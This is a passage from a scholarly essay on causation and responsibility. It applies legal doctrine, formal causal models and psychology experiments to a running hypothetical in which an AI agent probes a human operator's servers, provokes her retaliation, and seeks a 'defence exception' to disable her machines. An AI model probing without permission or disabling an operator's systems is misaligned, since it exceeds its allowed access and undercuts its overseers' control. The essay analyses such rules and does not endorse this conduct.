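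If we describe the outcome loosely, as an attack at some time, then provoking a determined enemy never counts as a cause, because the enemy would have attacked anyway. People don't reason this way about killing, which causes a death even though the victim would have died eventually. But if we specify the outcome down to the second it happened, a colleague who kept the operator talking after lunch also counts as a cause. For a defence exception, a sensible outcome to use is the attack that the agent actually repels, described in enough detail to include anything the agent gained by provoking it. If an agent provokes an attack on Tuesday that would otherwise have come on Friday, it can disable the rival's machines three days early, and the operator loses three days in which she might have called off her plan.

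Acts that enlarge an attack work similarly. Suppose the operator meant to shut down one server but was so angry about the probe that she shut down ten. The probe caused the loss of ten servers, and therefore of more than one, but it did not cause the loss of at least one, because she would have shut one down anyway. A rule could reflect this distinction by allowing the agent only the response it would have needed against the smaller attack.

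An act can also redirect an attack. If the operator was about to break into another firm's network and the probe made her choose this company's instead, the probe is a but-for cause of the break-in at this company. Whether it is also a cause of her breaking into some network depends on the version of the HP definition, if the model includes a variable for the other firm's defences, which were weak. Under the older versions, the probe is a cause, because we may suppose that those defences were strong, so that without the probe she would have tried the other firm and failed. Under the modified version, the defences must stay weak, and the probe is not a cause by itself. (Halpern gets the same results for the railway switch by adding variables for whether each track is blocked.) But the probe and the weak defences together are a cause, since changing both would have prevented any break-in. A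 rule that counts parts of causes therefore needs a narrow description of the outcome, or it will treat the agent as having caused a break-in when the agent only changed the target.

Some defenders redirect attacks on purpose by setting up a honeypot, a decoy machine that draws intruders away from real ones. Anyone who does this is a cause of the attacks on the decoy, but most people would not want an agent to lose its defence exception for doing so. This suggests that the rule needs some condition besides causation.

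### Attackers who adapt

A determined operator may adapt to whatever the agent does. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the HP definition gives the wrong answer in such cases. In their main example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine, and an assassin who sees the choice poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the HP definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim lives if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine and move the antidote there too. Yet the bodyguard had "no control over the final outcome", because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. An agent that can guard only one of two entrances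 to a network is in the same position if the operator checks which one it is guarding and uses the other.

A normality ordering doesn't solve the problem. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which would be abnormal when the assassin is watching. If we exclude abnormal scenarios, the bodyguard is no longer a cause, but the assassin isn't one either.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two requirements. The first, Counterfactual Eligibility, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the person who took it would have had the same information in the imagined scenario. The other, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, applies the minimality condition to the cause together with the actions held fixed. Their own definition meets both requirements:

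1. Find a set of actions, and a setting for each, that would together have prevented the outcome. No smaller set may do so.
2. Count an action as part of the cause if the person who took it would have had the same information in the imagined scenario.
3. Treat the remaining actions as the contingency, meaning the conditions under which the cause makes a difference.

The assassin could have saved the victim on his own by poisoning the water. A set that includes both his action and the bodyguard's is therefore larger than necessary, so the bodyguard's action is removed.

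This repair does not clear an agent whose probe set off the Tuesday retaliation, even though that agent also couldn't have avoided an attack that week. Removing the probe and holding the operator back on Friday would together prevent the attack, but neither change is enough alone. When the agent probed, it knew the same things as it would have in the imagined scenario, so the probe belongs to the cause. The operator's knowledge on Friday differs between the two scenarios, because in the imagined one she knows that she has not yet attacked, so her Friday decision belongs to the contingency. The probe is therefore a cause of the attack. But if a modeller combines her two decisions into a single action, attacking that week, then changing that action alone prevents the attack, and the probe no longer counts as a cause. A lack of control over the outcome therefore can't fully explain who counts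 as a cause, and the choice of variables matters here as much as under the HP definition.

The same researchers used a card game to test how often the definitions disagree. Two teams of two computer players, all following simple rules, bid cards for prizes over several rounds. The researchers took 250 games that one team failed to win and searched for the actions that caused this. In half of the six-round games, where that team took 12 actions, the HP definition broke the information requirement for at least two actions. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such violations in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The tests treat the researchers' two requirements as the standard of correctness, so they show that the definitions often disagree, but not that the new one is right. Even small games can have many causes, and one five-round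 draw had 19 combinations of a cause and its witness. The search also assumed complete knowledge of every player's rules and all the chance events, which nobody has about a real operator.

Their criticism of the degree of responsibility is easier to apply to provoked attacks. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water early in the evening. If he would not have tried again, his degree of responsibility for the death is 1. If he would have poisoned it later had he not done so already, the outcome depends on his first act only when we also hold back the second, and his degree falls to 1/2. By the same calculation, an agent that would have gone on probing all week until the operator reacted is less responsible than one that would have probed only once. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own held-back actions out of the count. They also replace the single most damning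 cause with a weighted average over all of the causes and witnesses. For cause c with weight b_c, the agent's degree of responsibility is

Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c,

where m_c is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, and k_c is the number of actions in the cause and contingency, apart from the agent's own actions in the contingency. The persistent assassin then has degree 1, like the other.

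### Dividing responsibility when behaviour is random

So far, each operator's type has determined her reaction. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for chance and measures responsibility with the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a total among players. For any group of players J, let v(J) be the probability of the bad outcome if the players in J do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. A player's responsibility is how much adding that player raises v, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join the group.

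In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. When neither car brakes, v is 1. If only the second brakes, v is 0.6, and if only the first brakes, v is 0.2. If both brake, v is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. The two figures add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

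We can apply this to the agent and the operator. If the operator attacks only when provoked, either of them could have prevented the attack, and each has responsibility 1/2. If she always attacks, the agent's responsibility is 0 and hers is 1. If she attacks with probability 0.9 after a probe and 0.3 without one, the agent has 0.3 and she has 0.6. When five agents have each given her a grievance and she needs three, each agent has 1/10 and she has 1/2. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these figures are shares of a total, and the operator has a share too.

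In the Tuesday story, the agent's responsibility for an attack on Tuesday is 1/2, but its responsibility for an attack that week is 0, because the operator would have attacked on Friday. This is a counterexample to Mu and Najib's claim that, under their measure, a player's responsibility never falls when we replace an outcome with a broader one that is still avoidable. An attack that week is broader than an attack on Tuesday, and the operator could have avoided it by doing nothing. Their proof assumes that if v doesn't fall for any group, no player's Shapley value falls. But the Shapley value depends on the differences in v between groups, which can shrink even when v doesn't fall for any of them. Anyone who used this measure in a defence exception would have to fix the description of the outcome in advance, because under a broad enough description, an agent would have no responsibility for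 provoking an operator who already planned to attack.

Mu and Najib don't present the measure as a definitive account of responsibility, and they say that formalising moral responsibility is not their aim.

### Predisposition in entrapment law

American courts face a similar question when the police tempt someone into a crime. Entrapment is a defence if government agents induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. The leading case on predisposition is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Jacobson had ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys while this was still legal. After the law changed, two government agencies wrote to him for more than two years in the names of five invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal, until he ordered illegal material. He may well have been ready to commit the crime by the time he placed that order, but the Supreme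 Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the prosecution had not proved that the government's attention didn't make him ready.

The dissent argued that the right time to assess his predisposition was when the government proposed the crime, not when it first contacted him. The same disagreement can arise about the operator's plan. Suppose an agent spends two years irritating her, until she decides to attack the company. If the agent then probes her servers once more, it can truthfully say that she would have attacked without the last probe. But her plan, S, was an effect of the agent's earlier conduct. On the majority's approach, a plan should count in the agent's favour only if it existed before the agent's first contact or developed independently of the agent. In a causal model, this means testing the agent's whole course of conduct as a single candidate cause. If we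 remove all of that conduct, the plan and the attack disappear too.

Predisposition differs from "would have done it anyway". A drug dealer who sells to an undercover officer would not have made that sale without the officer's offer, so the offer is a but-for cause of it. He still has no entrapment defence if he was ready to sell to anyone who asked. The test is whether he was ready to commit crimes of that kind, and an ordinary opportunity to commit one is not enough to excuse him.

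The test would also clear the agent in the Tuesday story, because the operator already intended to attack, even though the probe is a cause under the HP definition. This leniency makes more sense in entrapment law, where the test originated and where the question is whether the person who gave in to temptation should escape punishment. Someone who was already willing has a weak claim to that. A defence exception instead decides whether the provoker should gain a permission. The operator's bad intentions may mean she deserves little sympathy, but they are not a reason to let the agent choose when the fight begins.

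## The attacker's free choice

An agent that has provoked an attack can also reply that the operator chose to attack. The probe may have given her a reason, but nobody forced her to act on it. Under the HP definition, this reply makes no difference if she would not have attacked without the probe. Many lawyers, though, hold that a free choice breaks the causal chain, so that whatever led up to the choice is not a cause of what came of it. Applied to the operator, their argument has four premises:

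1. Her decision to attack was free. She knew what she was doing, nobody threatened or deceived her, and she could have decided otherwise.
2. Nobody else's act causes a free decision.
3. The probe could lead to the attack only through her decision.
4. If an act can lead to an outcome only through some intermediate event, it causes the outcome only if it causes that event.

It follows that the probe did not cause the attack.

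The third and fourth premises hold in the network example, where the probe shows up in her logs, she decides to attack, and the attack follows. Removing the probe can prevent the attack only by changing her decision. The first premise will often hold too, since people who retaliate usually know what they are doing. The remaining question is whether the second premise holds.

If causes are events on which outcomes depend, the second premise is false, because a free choice can depend on an earlier event. A guest who freely accepts an invitation could have declined it, but he would not have come uninvited. Similarly, the attacker could have held off after seeing the probe, but it doesn't follow that she would have attacked without seeing it. The premise seems obvious if we confuse what she could have done with what she would have done.

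There are two ways to defend it. One is to reserve "cause" for a stronger relation than dependence, like the one between a hot stove and a boiling kettle. The other is to treat the premise as a rule about responsibility, under which a competent adult who knowingly chooses to do harm is responsible for it and the inquiry stops with her. Either way, the attack still depended on the probe, and the defense needs some reason to think that the stronger relation, or the stopping rule, suits the purpose at hand.

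### Voluntary intervention in the courts

The classic statement of the stopping rule is in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. On their account, someone's conduct does not cause a harm if a second person's free, deliberate and informed act came in between, and that second person meant to bring the harm about. A very improbable event can also break the chain. Halpern and Hitchcock remark that philosophers often find this reasoning strange, while legal theorists find it very natural. A lot depends on the word "free", which has a demanding sense here. An act doesn't qualify if the person did it under threat, by mistake, to save herself or because the law required it. (Hart and Honoré treat giving someone a reason to act as a separate relation, with conditions of its own.)

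The English case *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) shows how strict the rule can be. Kennedy filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction because Bosque had made a free and informed decision to inject. The judges held that someone who supplies a drug in this way is never guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult. Bosque would presumably not have injected that dose if Kennedy hadn't given it to him, so the supply passes the but-for test. The judges quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely but does not cause it in the way that putting a kettle on a stove causes it to boil.

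In *R v Pagett* (1983), the defendant used a pregnant sixteen-year-old girl as a shield and fired a shotgun at armed police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter, although the officers had decided to shoot. It held that a reasonable act of self-preservation, or an act in performance of a legal duty, does not break the chain of causation when the defendant's own conduct prompted it.

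California treats such cases under the doctrine of provocative-act murder, which its Supreme Court set out in *People v. Gilbert* (1965). A defendant who does something likely to get somebody killed, such as starting a gunfight, and does it in conscious disregard for life, can be guilty of murder when a victim or a police officer reasonably responds with lethal force. *People v. Cervantes* (2001) set a limit that matters for the network example. A gang member shot and wounded a member of another gang, whose friends soon killed one of the shooter's own gang in revenge. The court reversed the shooter's murder conviction because the avengers had not been defending themselves and their malicious killing was an independent cause of the death.

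An operator who retaliates out of anger is in the avengers' position. If a defence exception borrowed this rule, the agent would not count as a cause of her attack and would be free to disable her machines. If she instead reasonably took the probe for the start of a break-in and cut off the agent's connection, she would be more like the officers in *Pagett*, and the agent would count as a cause. But a defence exception is hardly meant to let the agent resist a reasonable defensive measure anyway. The borrowed rule would therefore take away the agent's permission in very few cases, mainly where the operator panicked or made a foolish mistake.

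In the law of self-defence, an attacker's free choice doesn't always break the causal chain. The Oregon and Kansas jury instructions withhold the defence from people who provoked an attack for certain purposes, and almost everyone who responds to a provocation chooses to do so. If a free choice always broke the chain, these instructions would almost never apply. There is good reason for the difference from *Kennedy* and *Cervantes*, which were about whether to convict one person for a death that resulted from another person's free choice. A provocation rule decides only whether someone may use force that would otherwise be forbidden. Losing that permission is a much lighter burden than a murder conviction, so a weaker causal connection can justify it. The operator also remains fully responsible for her attack.

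### A fixed type or an open choice

In the equation A = R(E), the operator's response type determines her choice, so there is always exactly one answer to what she would have done without the probe. The probe can be a cause in this model. But someone who believes in free will might object that no such answer exists. If nothing settles the operator's decision until she makes it, then perhaps nothing settles what she would have decided in a situation that never arose.

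Halpern and Hitchcock use such equations to describe particular occasions. When they write that a match or lightning suffices for a forest fire, they mean only that either would have started one under the conditions at the time. We can read the operator's type in the same way, as a summary of her mood, habits and plans that day. This reading still assumes that such conditions determine what she would have done. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that the assumption can fail even in simple cases, because some nondeterministic models cannot be extended into a deterministic one made up entirely of realistic variables. The response type may be an unrealistic variable of this kind, convenient for the model but with nothing in the operator's head that corresponds to its entry for "no probe".

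The alternative is to let an equation allow several outcomes. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses multi-valued functions for this purpose. For the operator, the equation might be:

- if E = 1, then A can be 0 or 1
- if E = 0, then A is 0.

After seeing the probe, the attacker may or may not attack, and nothing in the model determines which. In fact she attacked. If we set E to 0, the only solution is A = 0, so the attack depended on the probe and the probe was a but-for cause. This is a counterexample to the idea that an undetermined choice must break the causal chain. The probe can be a but-for cause even if it left her free not to attack, provided that the model rules out an attack without it.

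The case is harder if the operator might have attacked even without the probe. If A can also be 0 or 1 when E = 0, then setting E to 0 gives two solutions. On the usual reading, "she would have attacked" means that she attacks in every solution, and "she might have attacked" means that she attacks in at least one. So it is false that she would have attacked anyway, and also false that she would not have. Whether the agent keeps its permission therefore depends on which claim the rule uses. The agent loses permission under a rule that preserves it only if she would have attacked anyway, but keeps it under a rule that withdraws it only if she would not have. The two rules are equivalent in a model with a fixed type.

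Open choices might also reopen whenever we imagine any change. Suppose the agent installed a routine software update that morning and the operator did not know about it. Would she still have attacked without the update? If we solved the equations afresh, her decision would be open again, and we would have to say that she might not have. Beckers avoids this by preserving the equations' actual solutions in every imagined world. The update affected nothing she based her decision on, so her decision stays the same. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) offers a different account of counterfactuals for much the same models, and suggests that Beckers's account may be closer to David Lewis's, since it uses worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the supposition true.

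The equations in the philosopher Tomasz Wysocki's underdeterministic framework also give a range of possible values without probabilities. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) defines actual causation for his own models. He asks what claims of actual causation are for, rather than following the usual method of matching definitions to intuitions about ambiguous examples. He answers that such claims test whether the models we consider plausible include the true one. On this view, a dispute about the probe is partly a way to find out whether we have understood the operator.

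*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) also studies open choices, using the situation calculus, a logic computer scientists use to describe how actions change the world. It splits each step into an action by the agent and a reaction by its environment, which the agent can't control and may not observe. An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause in every possible run of events in which the effect occurs, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one. In the paper's example, a robot sends a message, then moves through two risky locations to a safe one, and becomes vulnerable somewhere on the way. The move to the first risky location is certainly a cause, because the robot became vulnerable either there or at the second, which it could reach only through the first. The move to the second location is only possibly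 a cause. Neither the message nor the final move is a cause in any run.

If we treat the operator as the environment and her attack as a reaction to the probe, the probe is certainly a cause of the attack, because it is a cause in every run that contains an attack. In this approach, the direct cause is whichever action turned "no attack" into "attack", and earlier actions are causes if they made that step possible or effective. The approach does not consider what would have happened without the probe, so once a modeller has entered the attack as a reaction to the probe, the probe is a cause even if the operator would have attacked that day anyway.

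### Moves in a game

Describing the operator's attack as the environment's reaction also seems to overlook that she is an agent with options of her own. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance model events as a game in which every player moves at each step. Players are causally responsible for an outcome if their moves belong to a chain that brought it about, after unnecessary moves are removed. They have passive strategic responsibility if they could have avoided the outcome by playing differently while everyone else's strategy stayed the same.

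Their example is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter hadn't served the drink, one of the killers would have done so a moment later. The waiter is causally but not strategically responsible, since the attempt would have gone ahead without her. The guard is strategically responsible, but not causally, because he did nothing. The killers together are responsible in both ways.

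A provoking agent is in the same position as the guard. Under this account, an earlier move belongs to the causal chain only if it made a later move possible or created the conditions for that move to have its effect. The operator could have attacked the company at any time, and her attack would have worked just as well without the probe. The probe only gave her a motive, so under this account it isn't a cause, even if she would never have attacked without it. A modeller could change this result by making the attack an illegal move until somebody provokes her, but that would misdescribe her, since she was able to attack all along.

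Strategic responsibility gives the opposite result. A strategy assigns a move to every situation that could arise, for example "attack if probed, otherwise do nothing". If we hold this strategy fixed for the attacker, the agent could have avoided the attack by not probing, and is passively responsible. If the attacker's strategy was to attack whatever happened, the agent could not have avoided the attack and is not responsible. Here "she would have attacked" means that her strategy prescribes an attack in the imagined situation. Her strategy is the same thing as the fixed response type, and it raises the same difficulty, because both strategies fit what she actually did.

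Karimian and colleagues also define a combined notion, which requires both kinds of responsibility and is meant to be stronger than either. It would be a poor choice for a defence exception, because an agent that acts only by influencing other people's motives would never meet the causal requirement. The definition in effect assumes that nobody causes another person's free decision. For provoked attacks, a model with a fixed type or an open choice is better, because in both the probe can be a cause by giving the operator a reason.

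### Ranking causes by how normal the alternative is

We can ask whether the operator's choice lowers the agent's act in a ranking of causes rather than removing it. Halpern and Hitchcock's graded account of causation allows such a ranking. It uses a normality ordering on worlds, where a world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables in the model. The notation s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Two worlds may be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what complies with a norm, such as a law, a moral rule or a company policy.

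They add the ordering to the updated HP definition in two ways. First, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. Second, they grade one event as a better cause than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's. The ordering does not change what would have happened under any intervention, which still depends only on the equations.

They apply this account to an example about intervening choices. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, Anne's spill caused the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious. The variables are AN (Anne is negligent), AS (she spills the gasoline), BC (Bob is careless and doesn't notice it), BM (Bob is malicious), BT (Bob throws the cigarette) and F (there is a fire). The equations are:

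- AS = AN
- BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)
- F = min(AS, BT).

The term 1 − AS means that Bob also throws his cigarette when there is no gasoline, in which case it does no harm. Halpern and Hitchcock rank the worlds using the law's scale of guilty states of mind, which runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm. They treat Bob's carelessness as the most typical of the three faults, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice.

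| Case | World | AN | BC | BM | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is careless | Actual | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Witness for Bob's carelessness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob is malicious | Actual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Witness for Bob's malice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each witness removes one fault from the actual world and is therefore more normal, so both people's faults are causes in both cases. The better cause is the one with the more normal witness, and how normal a witness is depends on the fault that remains in it. When Bob is careless, the witness for Anne's negligence contains only his carelessness, and the witness for his carelessness contains only her negligence. The first witness is more normal, so her negligence is the better cause. When Bob is malicious, the witness for her negligence contains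 his malice, which is the least typical fault, so his malice is the better cause.

This differs from the legal doctrine, which says that Anne did not cause the fire at all when Bob is malicious. Here, her negligence is still a cause but ranks lower. To match the doctrine, we would have to add a cutoff, such as discounting any cause that ranks below a deliberate act. The difference is crucial for a defence exception. If the agent loses its permission whenever its act was a cause, the operator's malice makes no difference, but if it loses its permission only when its act was the best cause, the agent can keep it if the operator is malicious enough.

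### An agent that provokes on purpose

The operator had no intention of attacking until the agent probed her servers, whereas Bob's malice had nothing to do with Anne. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning, so one puts an antidote in a drink and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. Because the poisoning depends on the antidote, Halpern and Hitchcock rank the possible forms of that dependence by typicality, as well as the values of the variables. It is most typical never to add poison, less typical to add it only after an antidote, and least typical to add it regardless. By the same reasoning, the most typical operator never attacks, the next attacks only if provoked, and the least typical always attacks.

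Now suppose that the agent probed in order to provoke the operator. In the witness for the agent's act, the agent has no such purpose and doesn't probe, but the operator would still retaliate if provoked. In the witness for her decision, the agent provokes her on purpose and she ignores it. The first world is more normal if deliberate provocation is a worse departure from the norm than a readiness to retaliate, and a modeller who thinks it is will rank the agent's act as the better cause. Without some special reason to compare these departures, Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines make the worlds incomparable, and neither cause outranks the other. A merely negligent probe would rank below her deliberate retaliation, as Anne's negligence ranks below Bob's malice. An agent that provokes the operator on purpose therefore can't use the excuse that she was the more important cause.

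The agent might also avoid being counted as a cause by making provocation routine. Suppose it probes everyone's servers every night, so that not probing is atypical. The witness for its act, a night without a probe, is then either less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it, so it no longer counts as a witness and the probe is no longer a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same reasoning to explain why we don't usually call oxygen a cause of a fire. They discuss a similar worry about a neighbour who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. Their hunch is that the neighbour would be no less culpable for the dead flowers, but that people might be less inclined to say she caused the flowers to die. A defence exception that used normality would have to measure it by what agents are supposed to do, regardless of what they usually do.

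We must also be able to apply the norm without first deciding what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm like "don't cause problems" cannot go into the ordering, because we would have to know what caused the problem before we could tell who had broken the norm. "Don't provoke attacks" fails for the same reason, but "don't scan other people's servers without permission" would work.

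### Blame and foreseeability

An obvious objection is that using normality makes causation depend on blame. Whether the probe caused the attack should be a matter of fact that does not depend on who behaved badly. Psychologists have found that such considerations do affect people's causal judgements, but that could be a common mistake. Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single one out. Lewis called such selections invidious. If the normality ranking depends on moral norms, laws and conventions, actual causation seems to become subjective and vague, and to vary from one conversation to another.

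Halpern and Hitchcock accept most of this description but deny that it is a problem. In their view, the equations are the objective part of causation. Actual causation is a more specialised idea that we use after the fact to assign responsibility or decide what to correct, so they think it is reasonable for norms to affect it. Anyone who relies on a norm has to defend it, just as they have to defend their choice of variables.

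The reply is a fair defence of graded causation as an account of how we ordinarily talk, but it gives less support for using graded causation in a rule. Such a rule may already require that the agent acted wrongly or on purpose. If its causal condition also depends on wrongdoing, the same fault counts twice, and people who disagree about the verdict may not be able to tell whether they disagree about what happened or about who was to blame. The rule would be clearer if its causal condition used the HP definition without a ranking, and any condition about fault were stated separately.

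The debate about defensive killing may help identify that separate condition. Philosophers have debated whether an intervening choice protects people who contribute to a threat, such as civilians who make weapons. Two cases suggest that it doesn't. In Gun, a man tells a friend that he is going to kill someone but has lost his gun, and nags until the friend lends him one. In Coercion, a Nazi in a captured town orders the mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot several other people if he refuses. If the victim could survive only by killing the friend in Gun, or the Nazi in Coercion, it seems permissible to do so, even though another person's decision comes between the contributor and the threat.

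A more cautious view is that intervening choices reduce responsibility gradually, depending on how many there are and how free they are. The friend is only one choice away from the killing, and the mayor's choice is barely free. But the view has a implication that is hard to believe when ten people feed a small fire in a house, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. If they stand in a line and pass logs along it, only the person at the end throws them on the fire, and the rest act through other people's choices. If they stand in a circle, each throws logs on directly. The cautious view implies that the people far back in the line are less responsible than they would have been in the circle.

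A better explanation of why intervening choices seem to matter is that they often make harm harder to foresee. A shop assistant who sells a gun to a stranger is less able to foresee a shooting than a friend who supplies one knowing what it is for, although in both cases the shooting depends on one further choice. Adding people to a chain can also make an outcome easier to predict. Four relay runners, for example, may be more likely to get a baton to the finish than one runner who has to carry it the whole way.

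These cases are about supplying the means for harm, while a provocation supplies a motive, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to provocation. But foreseeability seems to explain our reactions to provocation too. One agent might probe a stranger's servers for the first time, while another probes the same operator's servers after seeing her retaliate against five probes. If she attacks only when provoked, each probe is a cause of the attack that follows it, and her choice is equally free both times. The second agent still seems to have a much weaker claim to a defence exception, because it could foresee the attack.

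Foreseeability must not be required when an agent acts on purpose. Someone who takes one bullet out of a six-shot revolver before firing it at his enemy is less likely to kill him, but he is no less responsible if he does. Similarly, an agent that probes a hundred operators hoping that one will attack cannot excuse itself by pointing out that each attack was unlikely.

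## How people judge causes when someone else's choice intervenes

Halpern and Hitchcock defend their graded account of causation partly on the grounds that it fits ordinary judgement, so experiments on how people judge causes can support it or count against it. The experiments also help predict how a human reviewer would decide whether an agent provoked an attack, since the reviewer will probably judge much as the participants did. In most of the experiments, participants read a short story in which two people's acts lead to an outcome, then rate how far they agree that one of the two caused it, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers change a detail of the story between groups and compare the average ratings.

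### Voluntary acts late in a chain

Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire. According to Hart and Honoré, if a second person then pours petrol on the flames, we name the petrol as the cause of the damage, but if the wind fans them, we name the cigarette. Hilton, McClure and Sutton tested this preference in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (2010) and found that people do favour voluntary acts over physical causes as explanations. Earlier experiments had found that people rate the first agent in a chain as less of a cause when the second acts voluntarily.

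In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked participants about both cause and blame. In one story, a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignores the call, and he dies. Lagnado and Channon varied whether the wife and the ambulance centre each acted intentionally. Participants always blamed the centre slightly more than the wife, and they didn't blame it any less when her overdose was deliberate. They also held agents more responsible for outcomes that those agents could foresee.

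*Judgments in causal chains* (Moir, 2021) points out that all the chains in this research ended badly. An attack is also a bad outcome, so that is not a drawback here. A more serious problem is that the wife did nothing to make the ambulance centre ignore her call, whereas the operator attacks because of the probe.

*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) uses a story in which the second act does depend on the first. Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies. Ben says he would not have attacked her otherwise. Ninety people in the UK rated how causally responsible each man was for her death, from 0 to 100. Ben's average rating was 89.9 and Adam's was 75.0. In a second study, with 99 people, the averages were 91.4 for Ben and 84.8 for Adam. Some people in the second study read a different ending, in which Veronica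 survives with a damaged leg and later dies by falling downstairs because of it. They rated both men somewhat less responsible and the death less foreseeable, but both men's ratings stayed above 75. In a third study, participants rated Adam lower only if he had not intended her death, whatever Ben intended.

So people don't seem to think that a free choice breaks the causal chain. Under a strict reading of Hart and Honoré, Adam did not cause the death, but these participants disagreed. The comparison with provocation is limited because Adam requested the attack, which is more than annoying someone into it, and because the phrase "causally responsible" may have led participants to think about guilt as well as causation.

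### When one agent's wrongdoing lowers another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid the gunpowder where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court held that the sale was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) examined whether people ordinarily judge causes in the same way.

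The first experiment had 60 participants. In the scenario, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends from an antique shop, and Bill gets the right half from a friend. When Bill bought his half, participants gave Sue an average rating of 4.40 for causing the couple to own the pair. When he stole it, her rating fell to 3.37, although she had done the same thing. Bill's rating rose from 4.80 to 5.97.

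A second experiment, with 120 participants, tested whether people were just trying to excuse Sue. In it, two employees, Billy and Suzy, log into a central computer at the same moment and accidentally delete some emails. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was forbidden to log in at that time. This was true even when the emails contained dangerous viruses, so deleting them was good and there was nothing to excuse. In that case, her rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90.

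The effect disappears when either act would have been enough. In a third experiment, with 240 participants, Billy and Suzy walk into an office and set off a motion detector. When it took two people to set it off, Suzy's causal rating was 4.11 if Billy was allowed to be there and 2.46 if he wasn't. When one person was enough, the ratings were 4.62 and 4.53. A final experiment tested unlikely events instead of wrongdoing. A player wins a game with a coin flip and a roll of two dice. When he needed both, participants rated the coin flip at 5.19 if the dice roll was easy and 2.88 if it was very unlikely. When either was enough, the difficulty of the roll made no real difference.

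Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering gives the same pattern if we compare witnesses across versions of a story. When it takes two people to set off the detector, the witness for Suzy's arrival is a world in which she stays away and Billy still comes in. If Billy is breaking the rules by coming in, his violation makes this world less normal, so her arrival is a weaker cause. When one person is enough, the witness under the updated HP definition is a world in which neither of them comes in, so Billy's violation doesn't occur there and can't affect how strong a cause Suzy's arrival is. The dice experiment fits too, since an unlikely roll also makes a world less normal.

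The modified HP definition fits less well. When one person is enough, Suzy's arrival is only part of a cause under that definition, yet participants rated it slightly higher than when her arrival was necessary. Perhaps people call something a cause if it is part of one, as Halpern suspects. But the evidence is mixed. Kominsky and colleagues cite other experiments in which people gave a team member less responsibility for a win when a teammate's success would have been enough.

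Kominsky and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, based on sufficiency. When someone breaks a norm, we readily imagine that they had kept it, and then ask whether the other person's act would still have been enough for the outcome. Retaliation breaks a norm, and we can easily imagine an operator who ignores the probe instead. The probe would then do no damage, so people should rate it as a weaker cause of the damage that actually followed. But in the experiments, Sue didn't lead Bill to steal and Suzy didn't lead Billy to break the rules, whereas the probe provokes the operator. The experiments are a better guide to a case in which the operator attacks only if two agents both probe her. If only one agent had permission to scan her servers, people would probably regard that agent as less of a cause.

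### Provoking someone on purpose

The main story in Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* is closer to deliberate provocation. A government wrecks farm machinery and burns food stores, and hungry industrial workers then raid a village and kill people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, and in the other the destruction was an accident. The workers know nothing about the plan, so their situation is the same in both versions.

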